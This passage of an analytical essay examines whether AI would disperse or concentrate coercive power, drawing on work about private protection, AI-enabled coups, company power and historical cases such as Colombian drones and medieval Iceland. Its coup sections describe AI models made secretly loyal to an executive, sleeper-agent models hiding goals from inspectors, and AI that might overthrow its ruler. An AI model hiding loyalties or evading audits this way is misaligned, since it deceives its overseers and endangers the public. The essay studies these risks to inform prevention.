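Bullock and colleagues also consider how AGI would change individual decisions by the state. The US tax authority uses simple software to open audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because it can easily process their returns. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich, which might prevent the collapse in audits that Hammond forecast. But an agency cannot punish an AI system for a bad decision, and if many agencies used the same model, they could all repeat its mistakes.

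Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a fraud detection system correctly identified bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. This finding somewhat supports Hammond's assumption that government is slow, though it comes from a single system.

AI could also change how government agencies are organised. Software might make nearly all decisions, with few officials dealing directly with the public, and one AGI system might run many copies of itself to do an agency's work. Bullock and colleagues think this could make government faster and more consistent, but they fear it would leave control with very few people.

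The last channel is democratic input. An AI model of a citizen's political preferences, called a "digital twin", could comment on proposals or even vote on the citizen's behalf, and elected representatives might end up supervising these systems. The twin could misrepresent the citizen, or someone could manipulate it. Even an accurate twin might deprive the citizen of a real part in self-government.

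To stay in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues propose technical protections for privacy, AI systems whose reasoning people can inspect, and agencies in which humans keep meaningful oversight. They also want large-scale public deliberation, competition law that deals with concentrated markets, and small trials of new institutions before a crisis. Some of these remedies conflict. Strong encryption restrains a despotic state but also hides people from a weak one, so they suggest letting authorities override privacy protections in narrowly defined circumstances. Most of these proposals would improve a government that is willing to reform, but they would do less for one whose richest citizens have already stopped using its services.

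### Bargains between personal agents

Krier develops the idea of bargains that are easy to make in a later essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates with other people's agents in a split second. If a family has a child with asthma, its agent can set a price for diesel lorries to enter the street. A delivery company's agent then pays or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero.

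One difficulty is that a homeowner could demand an absurd sum to let a building project go ahead. Krier proposes that each neighbour privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Asking for too much could prevent the deal without raising a neighbour's own share. People who repeatedly named extreme prices could also owe a fee based on those prices.

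Nobody would sue over a clean-air fee of a few pence, so Krier suggests enforcing many small agreements without a court, through reputation scores and automatic escrow, in which software holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed. He still insists on public courts for a company that refuses to pay, and he describes the state as a "framework guarantor" that defines property, enforces contracts and punishes crime. The state would also have to decide in law whether a resident starts with a right to quiet or his neighbour with a right to make noise, since that affects who pays whom. No bargain can protect people from someone who wants to release a pathogen, so prevention remains the state's job. Krier therefore predicts that the state will shrink but not be replaced.

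How much AI agents will reduce the cost of bargaining is uncertain. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes them as "poised" to cut transaction costs dramatically. Obadia (2026) claims that AI is already collapsing these costs, but he has a reason to be optimistic, because he is writing the thesis for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme is also mild evidence against Hammond's picture of governments that stand by, because a public body is helping to build the bargaining tools.

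A reader of Krier's essay pointed out that effort and expense can be useful because they show that a person is serious. AI has made it easy to send employers large numbers of tailored job applications, which makes it harder to match people with jobs. The flood of lawsuits that Hammond describes is the same problem. Private arbitrators would face it too, though they could charge fees high enough to discourage weak claims.

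### The claim that AI escapes the law altogether

Krier assumes that courts can bind whoever breaks an agreement. Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, thinks courts will no longer be able to bind the most autonomous systems. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) begins with "venture legalism", in which companies use lawful methods and loopholes to build AI quickly for large returns. Courts can still rule on what these companies do, such as whether they may train a model on copyrighted books without paying.

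Veitch argues that the resulting systems then start to act on calculations that no legal person made. He calls these acts "a-legal", a term he takes from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl for acts that don't fit the categories of legal and illegal. His example is an AI agent that runs on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers, and controls its own money and computing power. He adopts the phrase "machine sovereignty" for this independence.

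Veitch thinks authoritarian governments would do no better than democracies, because software can move abroad or copy itself, cannot be deterred by prison, and has no loyalty to a party or nation. States are also making themselves dependent on AI by building it into healthcare, tax collection and defence. He quotes a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". Weber's history of the state gives this point some support, because a government that rents its essential systems gives up some of the control that princes once took from their vassals.

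Law can govern the use of software even though, as Veitch shows, punishing software is pointless. He compares applying the law to AI with reading a criminal statute to a horse, but the law deals with horses quite well by making their owners pay for damage. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) takes a related approach, using the law that governs people who act on others' behalf. He accepts that ordinary incentives and monitoring may fail when agents act very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret, so he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability.

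Veitch's argument is stronger for an agent that has no identifiable owner and can pay for its own computers. Even then, a state might shut down the computers or block the agent's money. The agent would rival the state only if those measures also failed.

### Whether private providers would need the state's permission

Most of what Hammond describes before 2040 could happen with the state's permission. If a neighbourhood's cameras identify a burglar and the residents then call the police, the cameras have made the public monopoly more effective. An AI arbitrator also relies on the state if the winner needs a public court to collect the money. Even surveillance, in Hammond's account, shifts from the police to private owners because the law allows owners to do it.

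Private power without a state licence is easier to find in commerce than in policing. According to Lawfare, credit card processors decide in practice which categories of goods people can sell online. A merchant who loses access to payments has to comply or close, even if a judge would reject the rule. *Tech Elites Don't Just Evade the State, They Change It* (Cofone, 2026), a review of work by the legal scholar Julie Cohen, describes this kind of power as moving governance from public law into private infrastructure. But a legislature could still regulate card companies, so their power lasts only as long as the state tolerates it or cannot agree to act.

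Escrow could go further in replacing public courts. If software transfers a deposit as soon as an AI arbitrator rules, the loser can't resist and the winner doesn't need a court to enforce the ruling. The state would still have final authority if the loser could sue to recover the money and expect to succeed, but not if the deposit were beyond any court's reach or if suing would get the loser shut out of the market.

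Armed protection is the most serious case. A city government might license a company to run its drones and checkpoints, then later find that it had no other force capable of removing the company. The licence would then be a formality, like official status for a militia that the government cannot disarm.

### Whether competition would produce a new monopoly

Hammond does not think a patchwork of private jurisdictions would last. He expects stronger ones to conquer weaker ones, and the survivors to merge, harmonise their laws and sign treaties with their remaining enemies, much as Europe's feudal territories became nation-states. Nozick reaches a similar result, but in his account a single firm wins because customers move to the largest one, and nobody's rights are violated. Hammond does not offer that assurance, since his process involves conquest.

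He adds the condition that no dramatic technological change intervenes, and AI might be such a change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) calls the state a "tragic necessity" but says AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions for civilisation to take new forms. If AI agents could cheaply settle disputes between clients of different firms, people would have less reason to join the biggest firm, and several firms might go on competing, as Christmas concedes they could.

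Other effects of AI favour larger security companies, which would have more computers, more drones and records on more suspects. Krier expects customers to abandon bad AI agents because switching will cost almost nothing, but a family may have to sell its house to escape the company that controls its streets. That company could also use force to keep a competitor out. Lasting competition therefore seems more plausible among arbitrators of contracts than among firms that supply force. If one security firm defeated its competitors, it would be Nozick's dominant protective association, and its former customers would again need some way to restrain it.

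### Who would protect people who cannot pay

In Hammond's scenario for 2040, cities screen vehicles and monitor waste water for engineered pathogens, while people who stay in the countryside risk attack by militias and drug cartels. Even before then, cameras in a rich district might only shift burglary to a poorer one.

The compensation that Nozick's dominant firm owes to independents covers only their disputes with its paying clients, so it would not help a poor man robbed by another non-client. Independents would also depend on the firm's willingness to provide the compensation, since no higher court could force it to.

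Krier proposes public vouchers that would give everyone a basic agent for legal representation and other essential services, much as Sweden's school vouchers pay for education. A commenter at the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, objected that the rich would still have better agents, and that agents might differ in ability more than people do. Vouchers would set a minimum but would not make the bargaining equal. They would also need public money, and Hammond expects tax revenue to fall just as more people become unable to rely on public services.

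## Arguments that AI would concentrate force in a government or a company

So far the worry has been that AI would leave the state too weak, because attackers or private providers would gain more from it than governments would. Other writers expect most of the gain to go to a government, or to a company strong enough to dominate one. They argue that every ruler has needed other people's help, and that AI would remove this limit on rulers' power.

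### Soldiers who can refuse

Weber pointed out that rulers depend on obedient staff. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suspect that this dependence has done more than elections to keep governments responsive to the people they rule. A government cannot mistreat its police, intelligence services or army too badly, or the part of the population they come from, because these forces could overthrow it or let someone else do so. They can also refuse a particular order, individually or as a whole organisation. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people.

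Automated forces would weaken both restraints. Drones have no family in the crowd, and they would disobey an order only if they were designed to. The population would also lose much of its ability to revolt, its last resort. Kulveit and colleagues think that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it puts any pressure on the government.

Governments also depend on their citizens for taxes. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, while citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, its government could fund itself from the profits and would have less reason to educate or consult most of its citizens. The comparison shows a tendency at most, since Norway had well-established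 democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterward.

Force could become concentrated without anyone plotting it. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate because their rivals do, because software costs less than officials, and because AI systems, if their owners can control them, don't take bribes or build up power of their own. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for guidance on which laws to pass and how to write them.

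How much this matters depends on how well human refusal has restrained rulers. Soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states staffed by people have committed genocide. They claim only that such states eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. Automation would also at first shift the power to refuse from soldiers to engineers and technicians, whom drones will need until machines can do their work. But there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers, so a ruler could bribe or replace them more easily.

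Dean Ball makes nearly the same argument in *These Parchment Barriers*. He leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, though he writes in his own name. Ball observes that the monopoly on force has always depended on soldiers, police and officials, funded by taxes that people had to be willing to pay. He thinks that if machines supply both the force and the revenue, the public may have little or nothing left to bargain with, even if it keeps the vote.

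### Coups that need few supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, considers people who seize power deliberately. It assumes AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The paper acknowledges that these capabilities are far beyond the AI of 2025, but reports that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

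The head of an institution could replace its staff with AI that obeys only him. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be blindly loyal by default, because people would scrutinize any system that carried weapons. But a gap in the rules might still allow such loyalty. In one scenario, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots then carry out illegal orders.

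AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced his engineers with obedient AI. He could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, without any human employee knowing. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, until some of them controlled military equipment. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Forethought expects militaries to test AI systems carefully, but thinks a company with far better technology than its inspectors could hide a loyalty that the inspectors could not detect.

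Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. They might use these systems to develop new weapons without hiring anyone who could warn the public, or to take over robots the army already has. They would not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when those battalions could keep other units from intervening. They would also be well placed to plant secret loyalties in AI systems or to advise a president on how to get loyal AI into the armed forces.

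Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties, and build security that even senior executives cannot bypass. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. A leader who is already powerful could scrap these rules. Forethought partly accepts this objection, but replies that some of the rules would take more than one person to remove, and that many leaders would never think of seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity. That reply is fairly convincing for a country whose courts and legislature still work, and Forethought says its advice on prevention is meant for democracies.

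### A monopoly without legitimacy

A state captured in this way could easily pass the first two tests of erosion. Anyone who used force without permission would face near-certain punishment, and no private arbitrator could defy the public courts. The courts would lose only the power to rule against the ruler. Such a state would be a despotic Leviathan, and its monopoly on force might be more complete than any Weber knew.

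A coup of this kind would lack legitimacy, at least at first. Forethought calls it wholly illegitimate, meaning that nobody would have the right to carry it out. Weber asked instead whether the people ruled accept the ruler's authority, and that could change later. A government with superhumanly persuasive AI might convince many of its subjects to accept its rule.

Rulers have wanted people to accept their rule partly because coercion is expensive. Kulveit and colleagues cite Margaret Levi's work on how even keeping order and collecting taxes depend on most people complying without being forced. Doubts among soldiers and tax officials are therefore an early sign that a government's monopoly on force is in danger. If their work were automated, that sign would disappear, and the government could function as well as before even if everyone in the country stopped seeing it as legitimate.

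Allies' acceptance would also matter less. Forethought suggests that a coup leader could start with human supporters and then replace even the closest of them with AI, which could preserve the leader's goals far into the future. It adds that if the AI were secretly pursuing its own aims, the coup might succeed for a time, but the AI might then overthrow the new ruler.

### When a state needs a company's AI

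Both of those accounts apply to a government that takes control of AI. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026) describes how a company could gain control instead. Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of AI progress, begins by arguing that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use it to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to spot fraud too fast and subtle for humans to catch, and police may need it to stop drones that can hunt a person down anywhere.

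As long as several companies sell comparable AI, a government can change supplier. In June 2026 Cotra judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She expects a gap of that size to matter much more once AI does most AI research, because far more progress would then happen in the same few months. As a hypothetical example, a three-month lead would make a company's systems about 1.2 times as capable as its competitor's if capability doubled every year, and eight times as capable if it doubled every month.

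At that point, there might be no other AI good enough to defend against the leader's. Using Anthropic's model as her example, Cotra imagines people having to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". If a company had trained its model to obey the company before the law, police and soldiers who used the model would in effect be employing a double agent. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

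A milder form of this dependence already exists. Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that governments increasingly see, classify and sometimes coerce people through systems built by private firms, such as Palantir's software for policing and immigration. They do not think companies are replacing the state, since governments still claim to be sovereign. A government is delegating force as long as it can order changes to such a system or buy another. In Cotra's scenario it could do neither, so its permission would be meaningless.

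Cotra proposes two rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. Outsiders would need to verify that companies follow both rules. She does not rely on keeping several companies equally advanced, partly because a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe.

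### How likely each route is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post, gives the most explicit estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Most of that risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8 per cent.

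These figures assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both conditions hold, the estimate falls to about 11 or 12 per cent, not counting anything that might happen if either fails.

The author acknowledges that the ranges are wide and that the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Dividing a question into parts can expose a forgotten step, but it adds no evidence, and small changes to the parts can greatly change the result. If a takeover needed four things to go right and each had a 50 per cent chance, it would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, but at 70 per cent each it would succeed 24 per cent of the time. Few people could say with confidence which guess was better. So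 the 23 per cent is best read as meaning that one person who has studied the question thinks the outcome is unlikely but far from negligible.

The cut-off of 25 people would exclude a ruling party of several thousand officials who shared power among themselves. Such a party could count under *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, whose criterion is whether a small group can severely disempower most people in a way that becomes entrenched.

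The ranking of the routes is more useful than the totals because the author gives a reason for it. A company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and can stop it. In Cotra's scenario, the government might be unable to do either, because officials might not know what a company's internal model can do and might depend on that company for their own defence. But a government that acted early could take control of the factories needed to make weapons and the electricity needed to run data centres. Governments are also already contesting the terms on which companies supply them, as in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Company rule therefore seems to require either very fast progress or officials who pay little attention.

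By the same reasoning, a government is more dangerous, because it could stop a company by taking over the company's AI. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state, with the executive deciding what values frontier models have and when they are released. The 8 per cent figure understates what companies might contribute, because on one of the two largest routes a democratic leader needs a company as a partner.

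Specialists disagree about the main threat. Hadshar, in *New 80k problem profile*, reports that some worry mainly about the head of an AI company, some about a head of state, and others about economic forces that would empower a few people who never sought power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, and *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* attributes most of the work to three groups: Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. Agreement among these papers may therefore only reflect that their authors talk to one another.

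### The case for spreading AI power

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, thinks concentration could be the default but that people can still choose otherwise. In *All Watched Over*, Barak (2026) compares today's AI with the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which were huge, expensive and associated with the military. A movement of hobbyists who wanted computers to free people led to the personal computer. Barak admits that the comparison is imperfect, because computers became smaller and cheaper, whereas AI companies improve their models by using ever larger data centres.

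Barak denies that this settles who will hold power. He says legislators and institutions can decide how much safety or efficiency to give up for individual freedom. He also doesn't think market forces must put AI in control, because an economy is about what people value. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that people influence an economy by spending money, most of which they earn by working, so their values would count for less if AI did the work. Barak says society may need a new kind of economics but doesn't explain how people without wages would keep their influence.

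Barak's argument about safety is stronger. He accepts that the risks are real, but points out that governments have used real threats to justify taking away freedom before. There were many Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, yet he thinks people later saw that the sacrifice of liberty had not been worth it. He wants safeguards based on evidence about the danger and about whether the safeguards work. He also rejects the idea that well-meaning people should take control first and share it later, because revolutions that start this way often end in authoritarian rule.

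Barak writes that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." This is compatible with a state monopoly on force, because citizens could have capable AI for business, politics and suing the government while only the police were entitled to break down a door. The two goals conflict only where someone could do great harm with intelligence alone, as may be possible in software.

Ball thinks the balance of power is wrong in a world where any malicious person can easily harm millions, and also in one where a company or a small group of companies controls the economy. He would limit collective action to a small class of serious risks and keep it as modest as possible. When an AI system's action affects bystanders' safety or property, he thinks investigators should be able to trace it to a responsible person or organisation. In many other settings, he thinks people should be free to use AI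 anonymously. He concedes that his principles are in tension, and he has not yet said how to weigh them.

### Whether fear of dispersal could concentrate force

A state cannot hold a successful monopoly on force where rivals use force freely, so the predictions that AI will concentrate force and that it will disperse force exclude each other in that narrow sense. But both could be right about different weapons or different years. For example, thousands of people might use cheap models to attack software while one company had a far more capable model that it did not sell. Cotra's argument also depends on some dispersal, because governments come to rely on the leading company's AI only if enough attackers have AI too.

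Fear that AI will spread destructive power could lead people to accept its concentration in the state. Bostrom expects the public to accept surveillance of everyone after losing a few cities, and AI would make that surveillance affordable. Whoever ran the system would have most of what a leader would need for the kind of coup Forethought describes. Even the expectation of a catastrophe may be enough to bring about this concentration. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim describes the White House deciding by itself who may have access to dangerous AI capabilities, possibly the first time the US government has faced such a decision. Hashim warns that people who trust one president with this discretion will regret it when the other party wins, and he wants Congress to set rules. The decision is modest compared with a coup, but it gives a few officials control over who has the most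 dangerous systems, and their reason for taking it is the danger of letting others have them.

Remedies for concentration risk spreading dangerous capabilities too widely. If companies had to sell every model they used internally, as Cotra suggests, no company could keep a secret advantage, but anyone with money could buy a system able to find flaws in critical software or help design a virus. More people would be able to do great harm, which would strengthen the case for mass surveillance. Forethought instead recommends sharing capabilities with several independent parties. This creates fewer possible attackers, but somebody has to choose the parties, and the parties could collude.

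Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, in an interview quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He suggested some form of joint oversight by several democratically elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. Joint oversight might stop any one country from using AI to dominate the others. But each government would still command its own police, and could replace them with machines unless the agreement covered what its members did at home.

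## Historical cases of dispersed weapons and of courts without a state

Predictions that force will disperse and predictions that it will concentrate both assume that the cost of weapons helps decide who rules. The main historical evidence for this comes from Europe after about 1450, when weapons became much more expensive. Drones are a closer test of dispersal because they have recently given armed groups a cheap weapon. Private courts have operated in medieval Iceland, among Somali clans and among merchants.

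### Cannon, taxes and the size of states

The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that "War made the state, and the state made war." Local lords could defy their king from behind fortified walls until siege cannon began to destroy those walls. Fortifications that could withstand cannon cost far more, and so did the large trained armies that followed. To pay for them, a ruler needed many taxpayers and officials to collect the taxes. Rulers who had both could conquer their neighbours and tax them too. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

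In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), the political scientist Scott Abramson tested this argument on maps of every European state between 1100 and 1790. The average state more than doubled in area between 1400 and 1790, but only because a few became enormous. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. Small states also survived better than large ones. Abramson argues that before mass conscription, states could buy armies, and trading cities had the money to do so. In the fifteenth century, for example, Venice collected 60 per cent more revenue than France.

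The same borders also give Tilly some support. Two points chosen at random had a 9 per cent chance of lying in the same state in 1490 and a 23 per cent chance in 1790, so more of Europe came under a few great powers. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, but less likely in peacetime, when many states vanished through dynastic unions. War therefore helped the great powers expand without making small states unworkable.

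Abramson's findings suggest that the wealth to pay for force mattered more than the size of the territory. They cast some doubt on the argument that cheap weapons might break up large states because expensive ones built them. If Abramson is right, AI's effect on who has money could matter as much as its effect on the price of weapons.

Small states that pooled their money still had trouble commanding an army together. In 1385 the Swabian League, an alliance of German cities, raised more than 12,000 infantry, as many as a major power could field. Three years later it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller force, partly because some forty commissioners had to agree on each manoeuvre. AI that negotiated quickly might help such alliances, though their members would still have to trust it with their soldiers.

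### Islamic State's drones, 2016–17

The jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, in June 2014, but its drones killed no one until October 2016, when a bomb hidden in one killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By January 2017 the US-led coalition was seeing about one drone a day around Mosul, according to an American official cited in Defense One's *The Drones of ISIS* (2017). The group exaggerated its successes, claiming more than 37 strikes in northern Iraq in the first half of February, of which Iraqi media corroborated 10, according to The Washington Times (2017).

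At its peak that spring, Islamic State carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) quotes an American general describing a 24-hour period when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Coalition aircraft controlled the sky, but soldiers could only use small arms against the drones flying below. These drones, of a kind hobbyists could buy, briefly gave the group an advantage over the world's strongest air force.

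The drones did not save Islamic State's territory. They had killed few people, though they frightened many more. The group was already losing one Mosul neighbourhood after another in January, and Iraqi forces retook the city in July. Observers reported only seven drone sightings in September. By then, coalition aircraft had bombed launch sites and workshops almost daily, and ground forces had captured the places the group operated from. The fall in sightings is therefore weak evidence of whether jamming or other defences against drones worked.

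Rassler attributes the scale of Islamic State's drone attacks to organisation. The group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries and ran production through a central bureaucracy. The case shows how a cheap weapon helped an army that already had money and land, but it is little guide to what a lone attacker could do. Investigators could also trace the group's purchases, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model receives no shipment to trace.

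### Drones in Colombia, 2023–26

In Colombia, guerrillas and drug-trafficking groups adopted armed drones after 2023. The security forces recorded two drone attacks in 2023, 119 in 2024 and 277 in 2025, according to Infobae's *Grupos armados en Colombia han realizado 292 ataques con drones* (2026). The Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a security think tank in Bogotá, counted 318 in the first nine months of 2026, more than one a day.

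Counts vary because organisations include different incidents. Blu Radio's *El 2026 marca un aumento de ataques con drones contra las FFMM* (2026) gives the armed forces' figure as 173 attacks up to mid-September, but that count has also risen every year. Figures on who is responsible are less reliable. In September, official data attributed 145 of the year's attacks to groups linked to Iván Mordisco, who leads dissidents from the former FARC guerrillas. A defence ministry document covering two more months, described in enikos.gr's *Κολομβία*, attributed only 102 to his organisation. Either some of these attributions are wrong or the two sources use different categories.

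Drones injure many more soldiers than they kill. Infobae's *Este es el número de uniformados asesinados durante el 2026* (2026) gives the armed forces' losses for the year up to the start of December:

| Cause | Soldiers injured | Soldiers killed |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 243 | 13 |
| Combat | 58 | 23 |
| Landmines | 90 | 14 |
| All causes | 439 | 64 |

Official totals for 2024 to mid-September 2026 are 31 deaths in 688 attacks, or about one death for every 22 attacks. Six of the dead were civilians by the official count, although some non-governmental organisations count 12. The attacks have also reached more valuable targets. In September drones hit an air-traffic radar in the south-west, and in November a single attack in Tibú, near the Venezuelan border, killed four soldiers.

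The state has only partly adapted. Colombia's defence ministry says it detected about 9,000 attempted drone attacks in 2025 and jammed roughly 96 per cent of them, according to The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026). The other 4 per cent would be about 360 attacks, or nearly one a day, which is the same order of magnitude as the 277 on record. According to FIP, jamming does not work on drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. The previous government promised a national anti-drone shield costing about $1.8 billion, but the current defence minister says nobody had financed it or awarded a contract.

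President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026 and ordered a military offensive against the groups. There were 140 per cent more drone attacks over the next three months than in the same period of 2025. In Gazeta News' *Uso de drones em guerra interna da Colômbia cresce 132% sob Espriella* (2026), the scholar Sebastián Granda Henao calls the government's bombing campaign spectacular but not very effective. The offensive may have provoked some of the attacks or put more soldiers within range. But attacks were already rising quickly before it began, so the comparison cannot show how much the offensive contributed.

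None of these figures shows that armed groups have used drones to take a town from the state. In May, Noticias RCN's *107 ataques con drones se han registrado en 2026* (2026) reported that expanding armed groups had laid new mines on land the army had already cleared, but it did not attribute the expansion to drones. Guerrillas had controlled parts of rural Colombia for decades before they had drones. According to FIP, the groups use drones to watch soldiers and civilians, attack rivals and tighten their hold on areas that produce coca or minerals. Drones have clearly made the state less safe, and they have probably also made its monopoly harder to restore where it was already partial.

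AI could remove two of the limits on these groups. FIP notes that training a drone operator is quicker than training a fighter, and software that flew the drone would make even that training unnecessary. A drone that steered itself would also have no control signal to jam, so the ministry's 96 per cent figure might not last. But a group still needs people on the ground to govern a town, because it has to collect money and settle quarrels. Neither Mosul nor Colombia provides evidence about the kind of single, devastating attack that Bostrom fears.

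### Compensation and outlawry in Iceland

Settlers, mostly from Norway, began arriving in Iceland around 870, and for more than three centuries their descendants had no king, army or police. Their only public official, the Lawspeaker, had no executive powers. In 1979 the economist David Friedman used Iceland as evidence that a society could make and enforce law privately. In *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (2018), the legal historian Włodzimierz Gogłoza sets out Friedman's case and criticises the libertarians who built on it.

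In this system a chieftain owned the right to vote in the legislative council and to appoint judges, and he could sell that right, give it away or leave it to his heirs. A free farmer declared publicly which chieftain he followed and could leave by making another declaration. Chieftains needed followers to keep their influence, so they had a reason to help their men in disputes. This is close to the market in protection that Nozick imagined.

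Most disputes ended in mediation or arbitration. When a court did rule, the usual penalty was compensation, and the winner had to collect it himself or get someone to help him. Friedman pointed out that a victim could transfer his claim to another person. A poor man could therefore hand his case to someone powerful enough to pursue it, who stood to gain the compensation.

Someone who lost a case and refused to pay became an outlaw. Anyone could lawfully kill him, and it was illegal to shelter him. Sarah Constantin stresses in *Non-State Courts* that people became outlaws for defying a judgment, whatever the original offence. Someone who broke the law and then paid what the court ordered kept his place in the community.

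Constantin uses game theory to explain why this rule can end feuds. If two people deal with each other repeatedly and each answers every injury with another, one accidental injury starts reprisals that never stop. A "contrite" player also retaliates when someone wrongs him, but he accepts punishment for his own wrongs without hitting back, so cooperation can resume. The court establishes which of them was in the wrong. This partly answers Christmas's worry about the independent who can always appeal to his own judgment, as long as enough neighbours will act on the court's ruling.

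### Who could choose a protector

Gogłoza objects that most Icelanders had no choice of chieftain. In the early twelfth century, only about 4,560 farmers, each the head of a household, had full rights in a population of roughly 60,000. Labourers automatically followed their master's chieftain. An able-bodied person with no fixed home risked outlawry, and others could castrate or even kill him without penalty. Slavery lasted until about the mid-eleventh century, and throughout the period a man who couldn't pay his debts might fall into debt bondage.

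Even farmers with full rights normally had to pick a chieftain from their own quarter of the island. Historians disagree about how free the tenants among them were. Orri Vésteinsson estimates that there were 2,500 farm leases in the twelfth century and thinks tenants were politically free only in a technical sense. Jón Viðar Sigurðsson thinks tenants made up no more than a quarter of farmers as late as the thirteenth century and were fairly independent. If Vésteinsson is right, many farmers might have had to defy their landlord to leave a chieftain.

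Most people in early Iceland lived on scattered, individually owned farms, and excavations have found large differences in wealth from the beginning. Gogłoza therefore also rejects social anarchists' description of the country as a network of egalitarian villages.

### How Icelandic power became concentrated

Chieftaincies were property, so one man could acquire several. By the early thirteenth century a handful of families controlled most of the country, and a farmer who disliked the local family might have nobody else nearby to follow. The church tithe, introduced around 1097, probably made this worse. Chieftains who owned churches could keep part of the tithe, which farmers owed no matter which chieftain they followed.

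From about 1220 the leading families fought one another for control, in what Icelanders call the Age of the Sturlungs after one of them. Battles grew from dozens of men to hundreds or more. King Hákon of Norway recruited chieftains as followers and backed them against their rivals. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted his rule and agreed to pay him tax.

Friedman thinks this record is better than it sounds. He calculated that over more than fifty years of fighting, the yearly rate of killings per head was roughly the same as the US murder rate when he was writing. He also suggests that Norwegian interference may have caused the collapse. Others blame the system's own rules, which let chieftains buy one another out. The two causes operated together, so they are hard to separate. But even without Norwegian interference, nothing in the system prevented power from concentrating, and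 a court could do little about a chieftain whose armed men outnumbered everyone willing to enforce its judgment.

The Icelandic case supports Christmas's concession that several protectors can compete for a long time without one becoming dominant, and Hammond's expectation that conflict will eventually reduce their number. It offers little evidence of how soon this would happen with AI. A Mises Daily article that praises the Icelandic system concedes that the island faced no threat of invasion and so had no demand for an army. Private protectors in a modern country would have much less time before facing an outside threat.

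### Shared liability among Somali clans

Friedman later studied *xeer*, the Somali customary law, which people still use. Under *xeer*, a man belongs to a group of relatives on his father's side who have agreed to jointly pay compensation for one another's offences. They also share the compensation they receive when someone injures or kills a member. Traditionally, the compensation for killing a man was a hundred camels. Elders from the offender's and victim's groups negotiate the settlement.

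Relatives have to pay for the harm a violent man does, so they have a strong reason to restrain him. If he keeps causing trouble, they can disown him, which leaves him without protection. Because relatives share liability, a victim's family can expect compensation even when the offender is poor. But a clan's ability to make others pay depends partly on how many men could fight for it, so members of small or despised clans often do badly in disputes.

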